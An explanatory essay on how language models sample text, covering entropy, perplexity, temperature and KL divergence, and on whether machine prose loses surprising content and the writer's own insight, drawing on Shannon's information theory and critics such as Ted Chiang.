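# Why language models drift toward the most expected text, and what is lost when they do

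## How language models choose words, and what the claim is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write one small piece of text at a time. At each step, they calculate how probable each possible next piece is, given the text so far. Critics of machine prose say this method leads the models to favour probable, generic wording and so remove the surprising content that makes a text worth reading. That complaint combines several claims that need different evidence. It also depends on the word "expected", which has an exact meaning in the mathematics of these systems and a looser one in ordinary speech.

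### From probabilities to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by giving each candidate a probability. The candidates are tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives 50,000 to 200,000 tokens as a typical vocabulary size. Most common English words are single tokens, so a small example can use whole words.

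Suppose the text so far is "She put the letter in the" and a model allows only three continuations: "envelope" with a probability of 0.5, "drawer" with 0.3 and "fire" with 0.2. (A real model would give at least a tiny probability to every token in its vocabulary.) The program picks one of the three at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "drawer", it adds that word to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and receives new probabilities for the next word. It can write a whole essay by repeating these steps until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

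Each token a model draws changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes a model as a tree of all the texts it could produce. Each branch is a possible next token, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities along its path. If "fire" has a probability of 0.2 and "and" then follows with a probability of 0.1, the model continues the sentence with "fire and" about twice in a hundred attempts. By the end of a page, any particular text is extremely improbable, so researchers work with averages per token.

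### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

The measures used here come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, measured in bits. "Envelope" has a surprisal of 1 bit, "drawer" about 1.74 and "fire" about 2.32. Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and a word that is certain has a surprisal of zero.

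Entropy is the average surprisal of a source, weighted by each word's probability. For the letter example, that is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.49 bits. The maximum for three words is about 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely.

Researchers usually score a finished text by its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the text's average surprisal per token under a given model. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a perplexity of k means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options. Words drawn from the letter example have a perplexity of about 2.8, slightly less than the 3 of an even three-way choice. Low perplexity means that the scoring model gave high probabilities to the words that appeared. It doesn't show that the text is true, because a model can give a high probability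 to a false statement.

### Temperature and KL divergence

Instead of drawing words in proportion to the model's probabilities, the program can always take the most probable word, a method called greedy decoding. The same prompt then yields the same text every time, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that this text is generic and often repetitive. Drawing in exact proportion makes the text less predictable, but the vocabulary contains thousands of odd tokens whose tiny probabilities add up, so the program occasionally picks one and the sentence stops making sense.

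Temperature is the usual compromise. The network first produces a raw score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by the temperature before applying softmax has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability, so 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

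| Temperature | "envelope" | "drawer" | "fire" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.23 bits |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 bits |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.56 bits |

The temperature setting works on one token at a time, and its effect on whole texts is less regular than the table suggests. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a toy model in which a higher temperature lowers the entropy of the complete text. To see how this can happen, suppose a text begins with A two-thirds of the time and with B otherwise. A is followed by one of two equally likely words, and B is always followed by the same word. The three possible texts are then equally likely, and the entropy is 1.58 bits. A very high temperature makes A and B equally common, so more texts begin with B, after which the next word is fixed, and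 the entropy falls to 1.5 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode words drawn from one distribution with a code built for the other. Encoding words drawn at temperature 1 with a code built for temperature 0.5 takes an average of 0.090 extra bits per word, and the reverse takes 0.082. The two directions can differ far more. For example, a greedy program writes only "envelope". A code built for the original distribution uses 1 bit for each of those words, when none are needed, so the divergence is 1 bit. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because a code built for a source that produces only "envelope" has no way to encode "fire".

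### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the probabilities. In pretraining, developers run the model over up to trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In effect, this reduces the average surprisal of human text. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably do as a user asks. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning continues the word prediction on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference training raises the probability of whichever of two answers a human or machine judge preferred. Reinforcement learning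 on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, rewards correct answers. These post-training stages all move the probabilities away from those of the base model, and there are theoretical reasons to expect some of them to concentrate the output on fewer answers.

### Three claims

One of the critics' three claims is that machine text is more predictable than human text. To test this, researchers compare the perplexity of the two, or count how many word sequences in each are rare in ordinary writing. The claim is in dispute, since Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, found more rare word sequences in the output of all nine recent models they tested than in human writing.

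Another claim is that machine texts resemble one another, which can be seen only by comparing several texts. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask which distribution of answers a model produces and which it should match. They give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when a user wants a random number between 1 and 10. Seven is a good answer to any one request, so the fault appears only over many. If "7" comes up 60% of the time and the other nine numbers share the rest equally, the KL divergence from an even spread is about 1.1 bits. For longer texts, the common measure is embedding similarity. A neural network assigns each text a vector (a list of numbers) so that similar meanings lie close together, and the score measures how alike two texts' vectors are. The choice of measure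 matters because, as Rios-Sialer points out, a set of outputs can have a wide vocabulary and still convey essentially one meaning.

The remaining claim, that valuable content disappears, is the hardest to test because someone has to decide what was valuable, and to whom. Rios-Sialer argues that a model that suppresses rare outputs loses the cases that carry the most information. This is true by definition if "information" means surprisal. But typing errors are rare too, so rarity alone does not show that a reader has lost anything valuable.

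Any of the three can hold without the others. For example, engineers might inspect a hundred bridges and write their notes in a common shorthand, and a model might then rewrite the notes.

- The model expands the shorthand into full sentences. The added grammatical words are easy to predict, so the average surprisal per token falls. The notes differ from one another as much as the bridges do, and every fact survives. Only the claim about predictability is true.
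- The model keeps each note as it was and opens all hundred with the same bizarre paragraph about whales. The notes are now more alike. A scoring model that reads them one at a time finds them no more predictable than before, and no fact is missing. Only the claim about resemblance is true.
- The model rewrites each note in fresh and unusual words, different every time, and leaves out the new crack in a bearing. The notes are neither more predictable nor more alike, and the one fact that mattered has gone.

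### Expected by whom?

A text's probability depends on the predictor used to calculate it, and studies of machine prose use at least three. One is the model that wrote the text. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) uses this "self-perplexity" and reports that text written mostly by the model often scores lowest, human text generally scores highest, and human text modified by the model falls in between. This is roughly the order one would expect from the method alone, since a model's output follows its own habits. The paper cautions against comparing absolute values across models.

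Scoring the text with a second model removes the circularity, but the result still depends on which model is used. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2, a small and old OpenAI model, to score personal narratives and rewrites of them by newer systems. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8, against 17.7 for the rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for those by Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest drop is about 0.37 bits per token. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested 200 samples and found that machine text had a lower perplexity than human text under GPT-2 (30.2 against 40.0). Yet the file compressor Gzip shrank the machine text less, to 0.587 of its original size against 0.541 for the human text. Gzip uses only the strings that recur within a file, whereas GPT-2's predictions are based on its training data. A text with many different words,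 each likely in its context, can therefore have a low perplexity under GPT-2 and still compress poorly with Gzip.

By "predictable", the critics mean predictable to the reader, who may know things that the scoring model does not. A reader who remembers from an earlier chapter that the letter could ruin the woman might give "fire" a probability of 0.5 and "envelope" 0.2, and so find "envelope" more surprising.

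Text that a model predicts well is not always easy to read, either. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 496 human articles. They did not time people reading the two versions, but estimated reading times with a second model, which they had trained on records of people's eye movements. The rewrites were more predictable in context, but they used longer and rarer words, and the estimated time per word went up. The rewrites were also shorter, so the estimated total time fell slightly.

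Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, describe a sharper difference between human readers and language models. In earlier experiments, people read sentences in which Mary digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. Normally "shovel" is easier to read. When the passage had introduced Mary as a surprising person, "fork" tended to be easier instead, although not all the human studies found a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues then measured the surprisal of the same words under nine Llama and Qwen models. The cue made "fork" more probable, but "shovel" remained the more probable of the two. Their explanation is that a reader who expects something odd will accept any of countless odd tools, while a next-word predictor has to divide the probability among them, so no single one becomes more probable than the shovel. When the models completed such sentences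 themselves, the cue did make their completions more varied and less typical.

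## What Shannon's theory says about surprise and the value of a message

Rios-Sialer argues that rare outputs carry the most information, using "information" in the sense that Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon's paper is about how telegraphs, telephones and television can reproduce at one place a message selected at another. He left meaning out, writing on the first page that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". A telegraph company has to handle whatever its customers send, so its engineers care about the range of possible messages and how probable each one is.

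### Information as the cost of sending

Entropy, the average surprisal of a source, is also the average number of binary digits needed to send each symbol the source produces. In one of Shannon's examples, a source produces the letter A half of the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. A simple code would use two digits for every letter. A code that writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 averages 1.75 digits per letter, which equals the entropy, and no code can do better. Short codes save more digits when they stand for common letters, so the rare letters get the long codes and in this sense carry more information.

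Shannon also proved that entropy is the only measure, apart from the choice of unit, that meets a few reasonable conditions. For example, it must grow with the number of equally likely options, and splitting one choice into two successive ones must leave the total unchanged. He did not think the theory needed this proof, and justified entropy by results such as the one about codes.

A source that can produce only one message has an entropy of zero. Shannon's example is a machine that computes the digits of π. Nobody needs to transmit the digits, because the receiver could compute them with a second machine. Shannon added that this may be impractical, in which case an engineer can treat the digits as random. Whether a message is expected therefore depends on what the receiver can work out.

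English lies between that machine and a random string. Shannon defined its redundancy as the fraction by which its entropy falls short of the maximum possible with the same letters. Counting only patterns of up to about eight letters, he estimated the redundancy at roughly 50%, which means that the structure of the language determines about half of what people write and they choose the rest. Basic English, with its vocabulary of 850 words, is far more redundant, and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* is far less so.

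### The guessing experiments

Readers use much more context than eight letters. To measure its effect, Shannon tested people, who know the statistics of their language without being able to state them. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes experiments in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, with the space counted as a 27th letter. In one passage of 129 characters, the guesser got 89 right. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text can continue in more ways.

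In another version, the person kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five. The list of numbers contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn the numbers back into letters. The numbers are mostly 1s, so their entropy is low, and the entropy of the passage can't be higher.

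When the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. From how often the guesser was right on the first guess, the second guess and so on, Shannon calculated that the entropy of English was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 bits for 27 equally likely symbols. He could give only a range because he knew the order of the guesses but not how confident the guesser was in each. The upper figure assumes that the number of guesses needed for each letter follows no pattern beyond the overall frequencies. The lower one assumes that each context leaves a few equally likely letters, often just one, and excludes the rest. Shannon warned of considerable sampling error. He had also proved the lower bound only for a perfect guesser, although rough calculations suggested that it held for people too. At about one bit per letter, English would be roughly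 75% redundant.

Training a language model is essentially the same game, with probabilities in place of guesses. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) used four models to measure the surprisal of real text given up to about 10,000 preceding characters. For web pages, the result at 100 characters fell within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly as the context grew, with no sign of levelling off, so there may be no single figure for the entropy of English. Poems had more bits of surprisal per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles, but Scheibner and colleagues could not tell how much of that difference comes from poetry itself and how much from the models' training texts.

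*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measured about 3.7 bits per token, or roughly 1 bit per character, in 925 Reddit stories. Its estimates rise from children's stories through adult fiction to modern poetry. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026), using a method that involves no language model, puts human prose at 0.77 bits per character and GPT-5's at 0.74. Whatever the exact figure, most letters in ordinary human prose are easy to guess, as they were long before machines wrote prose.

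### Why random letters tell the reader nothing

A message can be very surprising and still have little value. The crudest of Shannon's methods picks each of 27 symbols with equal probability, and his sample begins "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". This method gives the highest entropy those symbols allow, but a reader learns only which letters came up. Shannon then made samples that followed the frequencies of letters, then of groups of letters, and finally of pairs of words. Each step made the text more like English and more predictable. The last sample contains the phrase "frontal attack on an English writer".

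Noise on a line raises the same problem. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and noise flips one digit in a hundred. Fewer than 990 bits of information get through each second, even though about 990 digits arrive correctly, because counting correct digits includes those that are right by chance. If the noise were so bad that the received digits had nothing to do with the transmitted ones, half of them would still be right. Counting them would give a rate of 500 bits a second, although the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

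Shannon solved this by subtracting the uncertainty that remains after the digits arrive. When 1% of the digits are wrong, the receiver does not know which ones, which leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty per digit. The line therefore transmits 919 bits a second. With pure noise, the remaining uncertainty is a full bit per digit, and the line transmits no information.

The modern name for this quantity is mutual information. If M is what the sender wants to convey and X is the text that arrives, it is

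I(M; X) = H(M) − H(M | X),

where H(M) is the reader's uncertainty about M beforehand and H(M | X) is the average uncertainty left after reading. For example, suppose a friend is coming on one of four trains, all equally likely, so that H(M) is 2 bits. The table compares four messages the friend might send. In the third, the wrong times are equally likely.

| Message | Entropy of the text | Uncertainty left about the train | Mutual information |
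|---|---|---|---|
| "Can't wait to see you!", whatever the train | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The time of the train | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| A time that is wrong in one case out of four | 2 bits | 1.21 bits | 0.79 bits |
| Eight random letters | 37.6 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The greeting is completely predictable and the random letters are as unpredictable as letters can be, but neither helps anyone meet the train. The reliable and unreliable times are equally hard to predict, yet the unreliable one conveys less than half as much information. If the friend sends the greeting and the correct time together, the average surprisal per word falls, while the mutual information stays at 2 bits.

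The result also depends on the choice of M. If the two friends had quarrelled, so that the greeting might not have come, its arrival would convey something about the quarrel, though still nothing about the train. We therefore have to decide what the reader wanted to know before we can calculate how much information a text has lost.

### Attempts to measure meaning

Warren Weaver, Shannon's co-author on a book about the theory, separated how accurately symbols arrive from how precisely they convey a meaning and how they affect what the receiver does (*Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, 1949). Shannon's theory is about accuracy. Weaver explained that information in Shannon's sense depends on what a person could have said. If the only possible messages are the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes", and both are equally likely, the choice between them carries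 one bit of information.

By Shannon's measure, static increases the information in the received signal. Weaver considered uncertainty desirable when it comes from the sender's freedom of choice and undesirable when it comes from errors. This distinction also applies to language models. A higher temperature usually makes their text less predictable, but the added uncertainty comes from a random draw, so the reader learns nothing more from it about the subject or the person who asked for the text.

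Weaver expected the theory to help with meaning and effect as well. He argued mostly by analogy, for example by calling distortions of meaning "semantic noise", and proved nothing about meaning or effect.

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel tried to measure the content of sentences directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* treats their work as the natural starting point for the subject. They began from the idea that a sentence has more content if it excludes more possibilities. Their running example is a census of three people, each of whom is male or female and young or old, which allows 64 possible populations. If all 64 are equally probable, "a is female" leaves 32 of them and carries 1 bit, while "a is a young man and b is a young woman" leaves only 4 and carries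 4 bits. This is the arithmetic of surprisal, applied to what a sentence asserts instead of to its letters, so random letters, which assert nothing, have no content under the theory.

The main objection to Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure is that it rates a contradiction as the most informative sentence, because a contradiction excludes every possibility. They accepted this and replied that information in their sense does not imply truth. The measure also assigns no information to "17 × 19 = 323", because that sentence excludes nothing. They had in mind an ideal receiver with perfect memory and complete knowledge of logic and mathematics, and they granted that such a sentence might tell a real person a good deal. This second result is a serious gap in a measure for prose, since a good essay often points out what follows from facts its readers already knew.

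Bayesian surprise instead measures how much a message changes the reader's beliefs. It treats the beliefs before and after the message as two probability distributions and takes the KL divergence between them, with the code built for the old beliefs. In the train example, the correct time takes the reader from four equally likely options to certainty, a change of 2 bits. The random letters do not change the reader's beliefs, so they score zero. Averaged over all possible messages, Bayesian surprise equals mutual information, but it has the advantage of also giving a figure for one message and one reader.

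But a message can also change a reader's beliefs for the worse. One that names the wrong train moves a trusting reader by the same 2 bits. The measure also ignores what is at stake. A nightly call from a hospital that reports "no change" 99 times in 100 conveys an average of 0.08 bits, while the winning numbers in a lottery that draws 6 balls from 49 convey about 24 bits, even to someone who has no ticket.

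### Why predictable words have a use

Without noise, redundancy only wastes time, and Shannon calculated that better coding could cut transmission time on a telegraph line by about half. On a noisy line, redundancy lets a reader correct many wrong letters from context. Shannon's main theorem is that a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes if the source produces information no faster than the channel's capacity. Above that rate, some uncertainty always remains.

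Shannon illustrated this with a code that Richard Hamming devised. It sends four message digits along with three check digits calculated from them. If noise flips any one of the seven, the receiver can work out which one and correct it. The check digits are predictable from the message digits, so they add no information about the message, but the receiver could not correct the error without them.

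Weaver suggested that an audience has a capacity too, and that a speaker who exceeds it would probably cause general confusion, not just the loss of whatever didn't fit. Linguists later developed a related idea, the uniform information density hypothesis, which holds that when speakers can choose between wordings, they prefer the one that spreads surprisal more evenly.

Levy and Jaeger's *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction* gives two reasons why spreading information evenly might be efficient. A steady rate close to the channel's capacity is the fastest that still avoids errors. An even spread also saves the listener effort if the effort of understanding a word rises more than in proportion to its surprisal. If effort is the square of surprisal, for example, two words of 3 bits each take 9 + 9 = 18 units of effort, whereas one of 1 bit and one of 5 bits take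 1 + 25 = 26, although both pairs contain 6 bits. If effort rose only in proportion to surprisal, both pairs would take the same effort.

To test the hypothesis, Levy and Jaeger used 3,452 relative clauses from recordings of spontaneous American speech. English speakers can ask "How big is the family you cook for?" or put "that" before "you". Without "that", the word "you" signals both that a new clause has begun and who its subject is. Adding "that" spreads this information over two words. Speakers used "that" more often where the next word would have been more surprising without it. The predictability of the clause still helped explain their choices after Levy and Jaeger controlled for other influences, including clause length and the speed of speech.

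The evidence for a general rule is weaker. In *Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices*, Juzek (2024) assembled 936 pairs of English sentences covering nine constructions. Each pair contained a sentence from real use and a constructed alternative. The hypothesis did little to help predict which sentence was real. Juzek counts more than three published studies supporting the hypothesis for every one with mixed or negative results, but notes that negative results often go unpublished.

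Researchers also disagree on what "uniform" means. By one definition, a sentence is perfectly uniform if every word is equally surprising, even if all of them are extremely surprising. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) describes uniformity across a whole text as a pull towards an average rate of information, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026) treats uniformity as one tendency that competes with the demands of grammar and text structure.

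Predictable words can help a reader even if speakers do not aim to spread information evenly. A writer who removed every word a reader could guess would produce something like a telegram, and some critics think recent models err in this direction by writing prose that is too dense.

### What predictability limits

Mutual information can also be written as H(X) − H(X | M), the entropy of the text minus the part unrelated to what the sender wanted to convey. That part can't be negative, so a text never conveys more than its own entropy. The same limit applies to the prompt a writer gives a model. If the reader could have predicted the whole text, it conveys nothing, and on this point Shannon's theory supports the critics.

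High entropy doesn't guarantee that a message is valuable, because all of it may be noise. A fall in entropy doesn't show that a reader has lost anything, either. For example, the information GPT-5.4 removed when it rewrote personal narratives might have been details of the writers' lives or just clumsy phrasing, and the perplexity scores would be the same in both cases.

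## The argument that a writer's own insight is lost

Several critics of machine prose consider how much the person contributed rather than measuring the finished text. They argue that if someone types a short request and a model writes the essay, most of the essay can't be that person's thought, however well it reads.

### Ten thousand choices and a hundred

*Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), a New Yorker essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, puts the argument in terms of choices. The writer of a 10,000-word story makes roughly one choice per word, while someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100. The program has to make the rest. It can average the choices of other writers, which Chiang considers the least interesting choices possible, or imitate one writer, which makes the story derivative.

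Chiang admits that the count is an oversimplification. Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter allows a rough correction. At six characters per word, counting the space, the 100-word prompt contains about 600 bits and the 10,000-word story about 60,000. Many words in both are easy to predict from context, but the ratio is still a hundred to one.

Clayton Ramsey, a university instructor, concluded in 2025 that reading the prompt was preferable to reading the model's output. As a test, Ramsey gave Google's Gemini an essay's thesis paragraph and asked for two more paragraphs. The 234-word response mostly repeated the original at greater length. Ramsey cut one sentence by two-thirds, to "Perhaps it stems from a desire for efficiency", and found that it had lost nothing of substance.

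The LessWrong forum post *posting some prompts* quotes two similar requests. Jacob Falkovich grants that models write well enough when a person specifies the whole argument, but asks why only Claude should then hear it. Byrne Hobart wants the prompt so that he can have ChatGPT write the essay around his own interests.

### The data processing inequality

A theorem called the data processing inequality makes the argument exact. Suppose a woman is leaving her job for one of eight equally likely reasons, four personal and four professional. Her reason, W, has an entropy of 3 bits. Her prompt, P, asks for a polite resignation letter and mentions "personal reasons". That phrase rules out the four professional reasons, so the prompt carries 1 bit of information about her reason. The model then writes the letter, T.

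Someone who sees the prompt and then the letter learns as much about her reason, in total, as someone who sees them in the opposite order. In terms of mutual information, the amount by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another,

I(W; P) + I(W; T | P) = I(W; T) + I(W; P | T),

where the vertical bar means "given". If the model had only the prompt to go on, the letter adds nothing about her reason for someone who already has the prompt, so I(W; T | P) is zero. The last term can't be negative. Therefore

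I(W; T) ≤ I(W; P).

A letter written from this prompt can carry at most 1 bit of information about why she is leaving. A letter that mentions only her decision carries none. If the letter says she wants to spend more time with her family, the model has supplied a plausible reason, and all four personal reasons are still equally likely.

*Intent Signal Theory* (2026) applies the theorem to prompts in general. A model fills in whatever the user left out with generic defaults. A larger model can't recover the user's private intention either, though it may do better with public knowledge, such as the usual form of a resignation letter. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the same theorem to separate three stages at which information about the answer a task calls for can be lost. Some never reaches the model because the input leaves out part of the context, and the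 model can lose more in its internal processing and in producing the output. A better model can reduce only the last two losses.

The theorem holds only if the writer's meaning reaches the text through the prompt alone. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) describes the same chain from intent to prompt to output, but says researchers would still have to confirm this condition by experiment. The "prompt" must include everything about the woman that reaches the program, such as files and earlier conversations. The comparison also takes the model as given. If the training data included her blog, the letter might reveal something from it that wasn't in the prompt, but a reader with the prompt and the same model could find that out too.

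She can also put more of her own judgement into the letter by asking for several versions and picking one. Choosing among eight versions can add up to 3 bits of information that were not in the prompt. Chiang describes how the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising his instructions, to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. Choosing 20 images out of 100,000 can add at most about 271 bits, roughly the information in 45 words of English. Miller's detailed prompts and revisions could add far more. Selection does let a person's judgement shape the result, but the person has to look through a great many versions to convey as much as a short paragraph could.

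### Editing a finished draft

When a model edits a draft, the writer's choices are already on the page, so any loss comes from the model's changes. Suppose a restaurant review could be any of eight equally likely drafts, which differ in whether the writer recommends the place, discusses the food or the service, and uses British or American spelling. The draft carries 3 bits of information. An editor that turns four of the drafts into one text and the other four into another leaves 1 bit. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) states the general rule that a process destroys information when different messages converge on the same message.

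The mutual information between draft and output is 1 bit whether or not the difference between the two remaining texts matters to the reader. A reader who wants to know where to eat has lost little if one text is a recommendation and the other a warning, but has lost everything useful if both are the same bland paragraph, one in British spelling and one in American.

If the editor now chooses at random among four wordings of each text, there are again eight equally likely outputs, with an entropy of 3 bits, but a reader still learns only 1 bit about the original draft. Edited reviews can therefore look as varied as the drafts even when most of the writers' distinctions are gone.

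When a model edits a draft, the writer can compare the two versions and put back what the model removed. When a model writes from a short prompt, the writer has no fuller version to compare with the output.

### Ideas that come from writing

The theorem assumes that the writer's meaning exists before the prompt does. Chiang had questioned this a year earlier in another New Yorker essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He argues that writers sometimes discover their ideas only by writing, and describes a first draft as an original idea expressed poorly. The writer senses how far the draft is from what they want to say, and this guides the rewriting. A person who begins with a model's draft lacks that guide. Ben Roy, quoted in Elezea's *No One Else Can Speak the Words on Your Lips* (2026), argues more strongly that people can't prompt good essays into existence because they don't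 know in advance what they want to say.

If Chiang and Roy are right, the inequality understates the loss. It compares how much information the prompt and the text carry about an idea the writer already has, and leaves out any idea the writer would have had while rewriting.

The economist Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, accepts that writing helps to form an argument but says that some parts of writing help more than others. Fourie imagines a historian with a document that doesn't fit the familiar explanation. If she asks a model for a draft before stating the problem herself, it will usually return a clear version of the familiar explanation, and she will then spend her time improving that draft instead of building an account from the archive. Another researcher has good evidence but needs three hours to write a page of English that a native speaker could write in one. A model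 can save her most of that time without changing her evidence. Fourie recommends that authors write their own account first and delegate the language afterwards. Fourie also predicts that scholars will drift towards the framing of a generated draft, but acknowledges that this is untested.

The slow writer of English also shows a limit of Ramsey's preference for prompts. If she gives the model notes in her own language and asks for an English paragraph, the paragraph contains no more information about her findings than the notes do, but most of its readers can't read the notes. Someone else might dictate a thousand rambling words and have a model condense them to a hundred. The inequality compares what a reader with unlimited patience and knowledge of every language could extract from each text.

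### The human ghostwriter

The proof also applies to human ghostwriters. If the woman had given one the same two words, "personal reasons", the letter still could not have carried more than 1 bit about her reason. A commenter on one of the critics' posts observed that most people who now use a model as a ghostwriter would probably have hired a person before. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) reports a similar defense of machine drafting by Daniel Kodsi, editor of the Philosophers' Magazine, who points out that writers have always relied on teachers, editors, friends and style guides.

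A good ghostwriter usually interviews the client, though, and each answer adds to the brief. Models can do this too. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) gives a model the task of finding requirements that the user has left unstated, by asking for clarification or by reasoning. Reasoning can make better use of the prompt, but only asking brings in new information about the user.

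Ramsey and Chiang each raise a further objection that does not apply to human ghostwriters. Ramsey considers machine writing worse than plagiarism, because a plagiarist at least passes on a person's thoughts. Chiang holds that a model has no intention to communicate and so does not really use language. Both claims are about what a reader should want from a text, and someone who accepts the inequality can still reject them.

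### Does the text have to be generic?

A generated story can be surprising even if it loses most of what the writer meant to say. In Chiang's example, about 59,400 of the story's 60,000 bits come from somewhere other than the prompt. A program could fill them with bizarre inventions, but the story would still carry at most 600 bits about what the writer had in mind.

Conventional text can also convey everything a writer has to say. Someone who wants to accept an invitation, for example, has one bit to convey, and the most conventional acceptance letter can convey it in full. Chiang makes the related point that a sincere "I'm sorry" is valuable even though the phrase is statistically unremarkable.

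To show that models fill the gaps with generic material, the critics need a claim about how models work. In a 2023 essay, Chiang compared ChatGPT to a file format that saves space by discarding detail. The essay opens with a Xerox photocopier that compressed a floor plan by storing similar-looking patches only once. The copy looked sharp, but it labelled three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres as 14.13 each. Programs that restore a compressed picture often estimate a missing point by averaging its neighbours, and Chiang suggests that ChatGPT does something similar with text. The comparison is loose, because a program that draws words from a model's probabilities writes "envelope", "drawer" or "fire", not a blend of the three.

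Pangram's *The Information Theory Behind Why AI Writing Sucks* (2026), a guest post by the science-fiction editor Joe Stech, treats an author's voice as a probability distribution over choices such as wording and pacing. Stech measures its distance from a model by the KL divergence, the extra bits needed to encode the author's choices with a code designed for the model's probabilities. In the letter example, if an author swaps the model's probabilities for "envelope" (0.5) and "fire" (0.2), the divergence is about 0.40 bits per word.

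But an author who always writes "envelope", as the greedy program does, has a divergence of 1 bit. By this measure, the most predictable writer is further from the model than the adventurous one. Stech requires the divergence to be "structured" as well as large. This presumably excludes some such cases, but Stech does not define "structured".

Stech blames preference training for the uniformity of machine prose. An unusual style might score 5 out of 5 with one rater and 2 with another, while a cautious answer scores 4 with both, so training favours the cautious answer. In this example the cautious answer also has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. If the second rater had given the unusual style a 3, the averages would be equal, and training for the highest average would favour neither.

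Stech predicts that trained assistants' output will prove closer to corporate communications than to literary fiction, but adds, "I haven't tested it". Pangram, which published the post, sells software that detects machine-written text, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that machine prose will stay recognisable. Stech also discloses that a language model helped edit the post.

### What the prompter did not know

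Ramsey's complaint that the output has less substance than the prompt fits an essay about the prompter's own opinions, but it fits the answer to a factual question badly. Someone who has never heard of the Xerox fault can ask why a photocopier might change the numbers on a floor plan, and the answer can add what the question lacked by explaining that the machine stored one label and used it three times. Most readers would want that explanation, even though it tells them no more about the person who asked than the question did.

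The facts reach the answer through the model's training, so the inequality sets a different limit on them. The model can't contain more information about the world than its training data and any other sources it consults, whether or not the prompter knew the facts.

Even that limit is looser than the comparison to a blurry copy suggests. As Chiang points out, the best way to compress a file of a million sums would be to work out the principles of arithmetic and store a calculator, which could then answer sums that were never in the file. He argued that GPT-3 had not worked out those principles, since it correctly answered only about a tenth of additions and subtractions with five-digit numbers. Models have since produced new mathematical proofs, from which every reader can learn something.

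Maarten Boudry's post *Show Us the Prompts* describes a text that could inform readers while conveying almost none of the writer's own message. Boudry, a philosopher, wanted to answer a Guardian op-ed that argued for degrowth. In less than a minute, Claude generated a reply of about the same length from mainstream economics and Boudry's earlier writings. Boudry posted it with a disclaimer, without reading it. A reader unfamiliar with the economics could have learned something from the reply, but not anything Boudry had chosen to tell them.

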